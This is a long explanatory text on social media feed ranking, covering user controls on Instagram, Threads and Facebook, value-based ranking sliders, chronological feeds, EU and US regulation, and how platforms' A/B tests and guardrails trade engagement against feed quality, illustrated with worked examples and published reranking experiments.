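Instagram's main control is Your Algorithm. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) describes its expansion from Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A user taps an icon to see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence her recommendations. She can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one, and the change applies to all three parts of the app. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", showing which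 interest led to them.

On Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X, a user can change her feed by starting a public post with "Dear Algo" and saying what she wants to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes her feed for three days, and anyone else can repost it to apply the same preferences to their own feed. Meta's examples are a live basketball game and a television show that the user hasn't caught up on. A public post is less suitable for someone who wants to see less about an illness, since others would see her request. In June, Threads added Your Algo, a feature that builds on Dear Algo (Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) gives the date as the 16th).

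Facebook followed on 13 October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported that users can describe what they want in their own words, for both the main feed and Reels. After a user presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. The question addresses an old weakness of the button, since a press alone doesn't show whether someone dislikes the subject, the author or the tone.

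Meta's *User Control* lists these features along with several others. Users can also hide suggested posts that contain words they choose, pause suggested posts for 30 days, turn off political recommendations, or switch to a newest-first feed of accounts they follow.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the reasons for Your Algorithm in a June post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. People used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow. Mosseri writes that this tool has "quietly stopped working" now that most of the main feed comes from accounts they don't follow. Language models made a replacement possible. People can't interpret the lists of numbers that represent posts in a recommender, but a language model can label a group of similar posts "men's fashion", and the user can then add or remove that interest by name.

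The name given to a group of posts may not match exactly what the user has in mind. Topics also can't express everything people want. Maria objects to the tone of the angry post on the school budget, but removing "local politics" would also remove the newspaper's report. Mosseri says Instagram is working on support for requests about moods, people and types of content.

In the most popular comments on a later post by Mosseri, users asked instead to see posts from the people they follow, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Instagram already offers such a feed as an option, so the commenters either didn't know about it or wanted it by default.

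### When a request and later behaviour disagree

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than a deliberate request today. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything they can find about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both people move on, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. People may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true, and watch time isn't a reliable way to distinguish these reasons.

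According to Trattner, Meta says it combines people's written instructions on Facebook with its existing signals. Meta hasn't disclosed a formula in these accounts, but a simple invented one shows what can go wrong:

score = predicted engagement + adjustment for the user's request

A recommender system predicts Maria's engagement at 0.50 for a disaster video and 0.40 for a local news report. She asks for fewer disaster videos, so the system subtracts 0.20 from the score of each one. The video drops to 0.30 and the report ranks first. A month later, a nearby town floods and she watches several clips about it, which raises her predicted engagement with disaster videos to 0.65. After the deduction, the next one scores 0.45 and ranks above the local news again, although she never withdrew her request.

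A user's request loses its effect sooner if the adjustment also fades over time. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. A Dear Algo request ends after three days, and *Meta threads dear algo algorithm* (TechYes, 2026) advises people who want to keep seeing the new posts to interact with them. In effect, the user's behaviour during the temporary period determines whether the change lasts.

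That makes sense for someone curious about basketball, but it works poorly for someone trying to stop watching something. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self makes the request, and the impulsive self can cancel it one video at a time without opening the settings.

Trattner would therefore treat some instructions as corrections that a user's later behaviour can't undo. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it indefinitely are separate requests, and users should be able to tell which one they are making. A pause should last as long as the platform said it would, even if the user reads a related article during it. A softer "show less" can keep adapting to behaviour, provided the platform makes that clear. Users should also be able to control sources and subjects separately. Maria might want to keep every story from her local newspaper, including those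 about floods, and remove only the disaster videos that strangers post.

Instructions can go out of date too. Someone who excluded politics after one election may have forgotten the setting by the next. A reminder or an end date would deal with this without letting a stray click cancel the request. Mistaken labels are a harder problem, because a system that strictly excludes "disasters" might hide a flood warning. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect, and wants platforms to show how they interpreted a request so that the user can correct the interpretation. This matters more for strict exclusions than for mild adjustments, because users are less likely to notice a mistake when the item is hidden completely.

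### A feed ranked by the user's own values

Sliders let users set the weights in the ranking formula themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built sliders for X feeds using Schwartz's 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used in their study of X. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, reflect similar motives, while opposite values, such as caring and power, tend to conflict.

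The system first uses the language model GPT-4o to score each post on all 19 values. A score of 0 means the post contradicts the value or doesn't express it, and 6 means the post expresses it strongly. GPT-4o receives the post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two posts that the researchers labelled. The researchers checked the scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. GPT-4o differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a typical individual rater (1.07). It did worse than individual raters on only three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

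The user then gives each value a weight w between −1 and 1. With v for the model's score on each value, the ranking score of a post is:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Tied posts keep the order X gave them. Suppose Maria sets caring to 1, equality to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the rest at 0. The scores in this table are invented.

| Post | Caring | Equality | Power | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
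| Appeal for a family after a fire | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Newspaper's report on the school budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Angry post about the school budget | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The report ranks just above the angry post. If GPT-4o had given the angry post a 2 for power, an error of about average size, the post would have scored 2 and ranked above the report. Both rank far below the appeal because a post that expresses few values gets few points. A plain account of council spending will usually rank below a post about kindness, even when the town needs to know about the budget. The scale also doesn't measure opposition to a value. A post that attacks tolerance gets a 0 for it, just as a football result does, so raising the tolerance slider won't move the attack below the football result.

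Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their own values. In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 Americans with X accounts filled in a 57-question survey of their values. For each of four rounds, a browser extension collected about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed. Participants then saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people (37%) got all four rounds right, compared with 6% expected from guessing. Participants recognised caring 90% of the time, but they recognised interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others, 47% of the time, no better than chance.

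In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders and watched their feeds change. Some could move only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all 19. They then looked at feeds of new posts and tried to pick out the one with their own settings.

| Sliders the participant changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 72.6% |
| More than one | 61.5% |
| All participants | 63.4% |

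Recognition dropped between one slider and several, then stayed about level. The researchers made that comparison only after looking at the data, and their planned test for a steady decline was not significant. Participants didn't find 19 sliders significantly more work than one. Some participants with a low limit were frustrated that they couldn't change more, while some with all 19 felt overwhelmed.

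The 47 people with access to every slider mostly used them in line with their values. Their settings correlated with their survey answers at 0.39 on average, and positively for 94% of them. The new order had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have an average correlation of about zero with X's order, so the figure shows only that the two feeds were different.

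Recognising a feed is also a much weaker test than preferring it. The experiments measured recognition and effort, and participants earned a 50-cent bonus if they answered every round correctly. The results can't show whether people would still want the feed after a week, or would adjust the sliders again when their interests changed. The sliders could only reorder posts that X's ranking had already selected.

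Sliders may not be the best way to ask users what they want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest plain language for requests that a list of weights can't express, such as wanting to see caring only in political posts. A platform could combine the two by turning a user's sentence into weights and showing them to the user for correction.

### Whether people use controls, and whether feeds change

Many YouTube users didn't know about the "Not interested" button, and Facebook users rarely chose negative reactions. The newer controls may get more use because some are easier to find. In June, Mosseri showed prototypes that open Your Algorithm with a pull-down gesture in the feed, and others that put buttons under each Reel. The Next Web reported that he wanted to turn the feature "from a setting to something that feels central", which suggests that too few people were finding it in a menu. Instagram's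 and Threads' announcements give no figures for how many people use the controls or how much their feeds change.

Evidence that user controls work is also weak. Mozilla's study of YouTube's controls has a chapter titled "Nothing changed", and the European Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Neither result covers controls that use language models to interpret users' requests. These could follow a request more closely or misread it in new ways.

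In the most recent survey of available controls, doctoral student Cameron Moy compared those on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) reports that Moy found nine common types, which vary widely between platforms and are quite limited. Moy adds that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content or how the tools alter feeds. The survey was an inventory of controls and didn't measure how many teenagers use them.

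The missing test is simple. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline is needed because interest in most subjects fades by itself. If disaster videos fall by 60% in the month after a flood for people who pressed the button, and by 50% for similar people who didn't, the button accounts for only 10 percentage points of the drop. A platform could measure this by giving the control to randomly chosen users. An outside auditor could create pairs of test accounts with the same history and send the request from only one account in each pair.

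Even if a control passed the test, that would show only that it does what the platform says it does. The control might not improve anyone's mental health or reduce polarisation, and Trattner says those effects would need separate evidence. If a control followed instructions perfectly, a person with an eating disorder who asked for dieting videos would get them.

### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed is the easiest alternative to understand and check. Maria sees what the accounts she follows have posted, newest first, and no prediction about her can change the order. But she also loses help finding the posts that matter to her. If the accounts she follows publish 30 posts an hour and she opens the app three hours after the newspaper's budget report, about 90 posts will be above it. An account that posts 20 times a day takes up 20 times as much of her feed as one that posts once, so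 the order still rewards posting often.

The best experimental evidence is now several years old. In the 2020 election experiments by Guess and colleagues, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but showed them more untrustworthy content. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* cites a study in which people who switched to chronological feeds became more likely to click on partisan news sources. But participants in the 2023 Twitter audit preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those Twitter had ranked for them, and X's chronological feed contained much more news in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

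A chronological feed removes the boost that ranking gives angry posts, along with the rules that demote unreliable ones. It may work very well for users who have chosen their accounts carefully, but users who follow 2,000 accounts and no longer remember why they chose them will probably be worse off.

Platforms often cite a drop in use as evidence against feeds without algorithmic ranking. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and others have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always declines when they get one. Hutchinson asks whether that is a bad thing. The decline alone isn't enough to tell, because people would spend less time on a feed that bored them and also on one that was easier to put down.

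### What laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give users some control over ranking. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommenders and the ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must make that choice directly accessible to users. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to predict someone's interests.

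Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* notes that a feed without profiling can be algorithmic rather than chronological, as long as it isn't personalised. A platform could show everyone the posts with the most comments, and the angry post about the school budget might do even better there than in Maria's usual feed. The article argues that laws requiring a feed without profiling neither give users what they want nor reduce platforms' power, and that legislators should require finer controls.

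Neither article of the Act gives people a general right to reset their recommendations or requires their instructions to have a lasting effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback whose effects are quick, direct and lasting. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms are protecting children as the Act requires. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation.

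American proposals deal more directly with platforms that dilute users' requests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes Minnesota legislation that would require accessible controls and limit ranking that ignores users' stated preferences. It also quotes a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make a feed consistent with those preferences. A court applying that wording would have to decide whether three flood videos can reasonably outweigh a request for fewer of them. On Trattner's view they can't, at least if the user asked for a pause.

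### Most people keep the default

One objection to these controls is that they make users do the work, while the company can leave the standard ranking unchanged and point to the controls when critics complain. The people who most need a different feed may also be the least likely to ask for one. A teenager who can't stop scrolling at midnight, for example, is unlikely to edit a list of interests.

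Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a feed shows each person 20 unwanted posts a day, and 5% of users find a control that removes half of them. The average falls to 19.5. If the company instead changed the default so that everyone saw 10% fewer, the average would fall to 18.

Companies also have reasons to leave the default ranking alone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has talked to platform designers and product managers, found that staff targets and rewards are often closely tied to engagement. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that feeds serve advertisers ahead of users, since companies tune them for the attention they can sell. Mosseri says letting people shape the app is in Instagram's business interest, which may well be true, but Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way to boost engagement. If that is their purpose, a company would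 have little reason to keep a control that made people happier but reduced the time they spent on the app.

Controls are still useful despite this objection. In the example, someone who uses the control gets rid of ten unwanted posts a day, whereas the better default spares her only two. Her choice affects only her own feed, and no default could suit both Maria and her neighbour. A company can also learn from users' requests where its default is wrong. If thousands of people remove the same topic, many others who never open the menu may dislike it too. The company would need to survey a random sample of users to find out, because people who edit their interests are unlikely to be typical.

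In September 2026, Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so that people would get a chronological feed by default. The plan was not yet in force. Hutchinson wrote that it could serve as a test for other countries.

Under the plan, users would have to opt in to ranking rather than opt out, so those who do nothing would get a chronological feed with its weaknesses, including the extra untrustworthy content that Guess and colleagues found. A ranked default with less weight on angry replies might serve those people better, though regulators would find it much harder to define and check. Much would depend on how platforms ask people to opt in, since a daily prompt could soon return most users to ranked feeds. The 2020 experiments are a limited guide to the plan's effects because they changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else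 kept the ranked version. If most Australians had chronological feeds, publishers would have a reason to post more often, and the feeds would fill up with their posts.

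## Testing a change and deciding whether to launch it

Most people keep the default ranking, so a company affects them mainly by changing that default. It usually decides which changes to launch using A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year. Executives can't weigh up every conflict between engagement and other values at that rate, so they settle most of them in advance, when they set the rules for interpreting test results.

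### Setting up the test

Suppose the team behind Maria's feed wants to give more weight to the predicted answer to "Was this post worth your time?" It starts with a testable hypothesis that people will find more of the posts they see worthwhile and will open the app about as often as before. The hypothesis should also include the expected cause, which here is tutorials replacing arguments near the top of the feed. If survey answers improve but the mix of posts stays the same, something else probably caused the improvement, such as a change in who answers the survey.

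Before seeing any data, the team then has to pick a primary metric, the one result that the change must improve, because about one in twenty metrics will appear to move significantly by chance. Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which a company can pursue an objective, and the usual metrics differ by level.

| Level | Period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts |
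| Team goal | 6 to 12 months | Changes in views, daily users and quality |
| Launch decision | 1 to 2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
| Ranking score | Each time a feed loads | Predicted clicks and predicted quality |

A team that launches a change because clicks rose is assuming that more clicks will lead to more daily users later. A leaked Facebook document from 2020 described survey measures of satisfaction with the whole app as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The team behind Maria's feed therefore uses survey answers about individual posts. It collects them from a random sample of users and keeps them out of the model's training data, so that it doesn't test the model on answers the model was trained on.

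Finally, the team sets guardrails, which limit how far other metrics may worsen. The only guardrail in this example is that sessions (visits to the app) per user must not fall by more than 0.10%.

### Passing and failing

After two weeks, favourable survey answers are up 3%, far more than chance would explain. Sessions are down 0.05%, with a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between −0.13% and +0.03%. Part of that interval is below −0.10%, so the change fails.

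The team could repeat the test with more users. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many users would halve it to 0.04 percentage points. If the estimate stays at −0.05%, the interval runs from −0.09% to −0.01%, and the change passes.

The team therefore rejects the change after the first test, when it can't tell whether sessions fell, and launches it after the second, which shows that they did. The rule still makes sense because it requires evidence that any loss is small. If the team instead rejected a change only when a loss was statistically significant, it would make the opposite decision after each test.

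The estimate may not hold, of course. The table shows how often the change would pass the guardrail, depending on its true effect.

| True effect on sessions | First test | Four times the users |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| None | 69% | Over 99% |
| −0.05% | 23% | 69% |

With the smaller sample, a change that has no effect on sessions fails almost a third of the time, while one that raises sessions rarely fails. Combining a strict guardrail with a small test therefore favours changes that increase engagement, even unintentionally.

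Adding users to a test is often difficult because the service needs them for other tests. Meta measured sessions to within 0.026% in its test of Retentive Relevance, but few services are large enough to do that. A newspaper app that can measure visits only to within 8% would need 10,000 times as many readers to reach the 0.08% in this example. It would do better to set a looser guardrail and rely more on editors' judgement. Teams should not keep a test running until the interval clears the guardrail, because checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the change will pass by chance.

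### The values in a guardrail

Someone chose the −0.10% guardrail, though it looks like a technical figure. Suppose users found 60 of every 100 posts worthwhile before the change. A 3% rise brings that to almost 62. Even with one session in 2,000 lost, the total number of worthwhile posts that people see rises by about 2.95%. Judging by users' own answers, the lost sessions harm them very little. The guardrail mainly protects the company's interest in visits and creators' interest in an audience.

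If the limit had been −0.15%, the change would have passed the first time. The actual limit would also have blocked a change that improved survey answers by 30%, because no benefit can make up for crossing it. It protects sessions the way a floor on predicted survey answers would protect quality. The team could reverse the roles by making sessions the primary metric and allowing survey answers to fall by no more than 0.10%. The team would then have to show that a change that raises engagement doesn't make the feed less worthwhile.

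Cunningham says companies treat their guardrails flexibly and often justify them as incentives for staff. He doubts that a hard limit reflects what a company really wants, since the metric changes are small and a loss of 0.11% is hardly worse than one of 0.09%. He also estimates that sensitive content typically affects retention by 0.1% or less. A guardrail of −0.10% is therefore about the size of the effect of demoting hate speech or fiercely partisan posts, so a small adjustment to the limit could determine whether a platform demotes them.

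A company could instead state an exchange rate. If it accepts a 0.02% loss of sessions for each 1% rise in favourable answers, a 3% rise justifies a loss of up to 0.06%, so the estimated loss of 0.05% is just acceptable. Executives may be uncomfortable trading users' opinions against sessions so explicitly, but the guardrail already implies an exchange rate between them.

### Why short tests favour engagement

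According to Sigerson and colleagues, tests typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. That is long enough to see a change in clicks, which respond as soon as the feed does. Whether people come back depends on habits and expectations, which take longer to change. On social media, the workshop's participants said, the effect of a ranking change on daily users reaches half its eventual size after about a month. If it grows along a smooth curve, then:

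share of the eventual effect visible after t days = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 30)

This gives 15% after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately reduces clicks by 0.5% and eventually raises daily users by 0.2%. After two weeks, the team sees the full loss of clicks but a gain in users of only about 0.06%. With a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points, it can't distinguish that gain from zero, so a change that would have helped the company appears only to reduce clicks.

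The delay can also hide harm. If sessions follow the same curve as daily users, the 0.05% drop in sessions in Maria's feed would eventually grow to about 0.18%, well past the guardrail. The team therefore has to decide whether the guardrail applies to the effect after two weeks or to the final effect.

Short tests also include too many heavy users, because someone who opens the app once a month may not open it during the test. A two-week test mostly misses people who have nearly given up on the service, and they might respond most to a better feed.

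### When the long run differs

A short test usually gets at least the direction of an effect right. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment where a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. Sigerson and colleagues add that reversals are probably overrepresented in published cases because they make better stories.

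These figures are less reassuring for changes to content quality, which the experts named as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, along with pricing and aggressive money-making in games. Five per cent of 200 tests is ten, and if those ten were mostly about quality, the error rate for quality changes could be high. Two months may also be too short. Facebook learned only after two years that removing its quality terms had made users less active. Turning off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist to show advertisements, had the biggest effect.

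Other published experiments also changed direction or size.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Bing deliberately makes search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | They return less often |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users rise by 7% | The gain shrinks to 2.5% |
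| Pandora, a music service, changes how many adverts it plays | Effects visible at two months | Effects up to more than twice as large after a year |

The Facebook result probably occurred because each notification can bring somebody back that day, but people who get a run of useless ones learn to ignore them all. A two-week test would have recorded the lost visits but missed most of the recovered trust. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram later cut notifications substantially too, with no decline in engagement, by sending them only where they were likely to make a difference. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further reduction and a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weak evidence by itself, because it would have risen even if Instagram had only dropped the notifications that people clicked least.

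A longer test doesn't always strengthen the case for quality over engagement. When Facebook tested a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The chronological feed in the 2020 election study reduced time spent by an average of 20% over three months. The two feeds weren't identical, but a team that stopped after ten days would probably have underestimated how much people's use depended on ranking.

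Some companies try to forecast long-run effects by combining several short-run metrics in a statistical model. The experts found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, the early effect on the metric the company cares about. Models trained on ordinary usage data can mistake correlation for causation, because people with plenty of free time are active both this week and next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, such methods often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

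Sigerson and colleagues accept that people who know a change well should adjust a forecast. A team demoting clickbait has good reason to expect a delayed benefit. But anyone whose change has failed can say that it will bring benefits in two years, so the claim needs its own test.

### Long-running comparison groups

A company can launch a change and still keep a small random group on the old version for months. At least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more. Twitter kept a group on chronological feeds from 2016, and users in that group later saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

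Holdout groups, users who don't receive a change, take engineering time and deny some people a better product, so companies reserve them for their biggest changes. Companies also stop very harmful tests early, which leaves few long-run results for bad changes. A single holdout group often goes without all the changes a team makes in a year. Comparing that group with other users shows the combined effect of the changes, but not which of them helped.

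A test's result can also depend on whether the comparison group ever had the feature. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranked feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The effects on political attitudes were similarly asymmetric. If a company tests a feature by removing it from people who have used it for years, it can miss effects that have become permanent. It learns more by withholding the feature from some users from the start.

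That is hard to justify when the feature protects people. Meta measures its moderation by leaving a small sample of rule-breaking posts up for at most seven days, but it never delays action on severe violations such as the sexual exploitation of children. The time limit reduces the harm, but a test that short can't reveal effects that build up over months. The teenager who died in 2022 was in TikTok's control group, which shows how serious the risk can be.

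The team behind Maria's feed faces a much smaller risk. After the second test, it could launch the change for 95% of users and keep the other 5% on the old ranking for six months, long enough for 98% of the effect to appear, based on the curve above. Before the launch, the team should write down what would make it reverse the change, such as a fall in sessions of more than 0.2%. Otherwise, people who have spent half a year on the change will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

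### "Bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) uses internal documents and interviews to describe a similar decision that Facebook faced in 2020. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. A team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts that users were predicted to call bad.

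In early tests, users saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left a larger amount of objectionable material in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

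Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the employees who had spoken to the newspaper had no authority over decisions. His reply doesn't contradict the internal summary, because Facebook could have had other reasons for wanting one version of a change and still have chosen between the two versions by their effect on sessions.

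Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell or how long the tests ran, so it's unclear whether the loss was temporary. The lost sessions might have returned within months, as watch time did at YouTube, if users were objecting to clickbait and falsehoods. But if they were objecting to fierce partisanship, the loss could have lasted, since Cunningham says that demoting such posts often hurts retention. Before weakening the change, Facebook could have used a long-running comparison group to learn whether sessions would recover.

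The same report describes a launch without this kind of caution. Days after the 2020 election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers. The change made large news organisations more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", though its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

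### Reranking experiments by outsiders

Companies publish few of their tests, but researchers can now change people's feeds without a platform's help. *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, a *Nature* paper by William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues, compares three rankings tested through custom feeds on Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduces the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

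Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content most, showing about 37% more than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase for political posts alone after the election. On Bluesky as a whole, 6% of posts were toxic. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged material than the engagement feed.

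People with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, but the university's two publications give opposite accounts of how. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Northwestern's remark that the result surprised the researchers, and with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract visible objections.

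After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. This is good evidence that calmer feeds don't have to bore people. Neither account gives a figure for how often people came back, which a company would want to know. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the researchers' engagement ranking lacked the years of adjustment behind a commercial one.

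The sources also differ on what the diversified feed did. Kellogg Insight says it made no judgements about content and only showed less from the loudest accounts. Northwestern says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern is right, part of the fall in toxicity came directly from designing the algorithm to show fewer toxic posts.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank posts on X, moving those that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules up or down the feed. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, was published in *Science* in 2025. The study lasted ten days, with changed feeds for seven of them, and 1,256 people completed it. Those who saw fewer such posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the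 other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

The researchers found no significant change in engagement. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, daily sessions were 1.49, against 1.53 in its comparison group, and people liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96%. These drops of about 3% and 16% may be due to chance, so the change would pass a rule that blocks a launch only when a loss is proven. But a team with a guardrail of −0.10% couldn't launch on this evidence, because it would have to show that any loss was within that limit.

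*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest and longest of these experiments, randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five new feed rankings or to the platforms' own, for up to six months from September 2024. Across the five new rankings combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

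Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The rise suggests that X, at that time, could have had both calmer political content and more use, which would mean it wasn't yet on the Pareto frontier in Cunningham's graph.

The users' own experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Three of the rankings show how this conflict varies.

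| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Raises compassionate and reasoned posts, lowers insults and outrage | −0.042 | No significant fall |
| Adds news from 95 credible sources | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

Adding news improved relations between the parties the most, but it also harmed people's experience the most, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because it displaced posts that people valued. An editor might accept that tradeoff, but a team whose primary metric was user experience would reject it. The first ranking looks like the better candidate for launch.

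The effect on polarisation is small and only just significant, and it was one of ten planned outcomes. Ten independent outcomes would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The effect is more believable because it resembles the result on X. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, but no experiment on scattered individuals can confirm that.

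In an experiment described by the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and another algorithm improved the accuracy of people's factual judgements. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) simulates the effect of replacing part of each user's feed with random posts. When 60% of posts are random, users who share toxic material share less of it, mainly because their behaviour changes. At 80% or more, toxic sharing falls a lot, but mainly because people use the platform less. A team that sees toxic sharing fall in a test should therefore check whether users have changed their behaviour or are using the platform less.

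### After the launch

A change can pass every test and still stop working after launch. One of the main reasons is that publishers adapt to it, which an A/B test can't reveal. If 1% of users have a new ranking, publishers gain almost nothing by adapting, but once everyone has it, their whole audience depends on it. A publisher might respond to Maria's new feed with better tutorials, or with ordinary arguments relabelled as tutorials.

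The proxy, here the predicted survey answer, can also become less accurate over time as users' tastes change, new kinds of post appear, or the company's own staff exploit the metric. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that knows people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team starts notifying everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60.

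Each kind of failure produces different signs, which the team can look for if it keeps its comparison group and continues to survey a random sample of users.

| What goes wrong | What the team would see |
|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | The effect shrinks the longer people have had the change, but people who have just received it still respond strongly |
| Producers adapt | Users rate new posts worse than the model predicts, while predictions for older posts remain accurate |
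| The proxy drifts | Predictions become wrong for old and new posts alike, or good answers no longer go with return visits |
| Later launches undo the gain | Predictions remain accurate, but the lead over a group that received none of the changes shrinks, often in steps on launch dates |

The last of these is easy to miss because no single launch causes it. Suppose ten later changes each reduce favourable answers by 0.3%, which is too little for their individual tests to detect, so all ten pass their guardrails. Together they reduce favourable answers by almost 3%, which cancels the whole improvement to Maria's feed.

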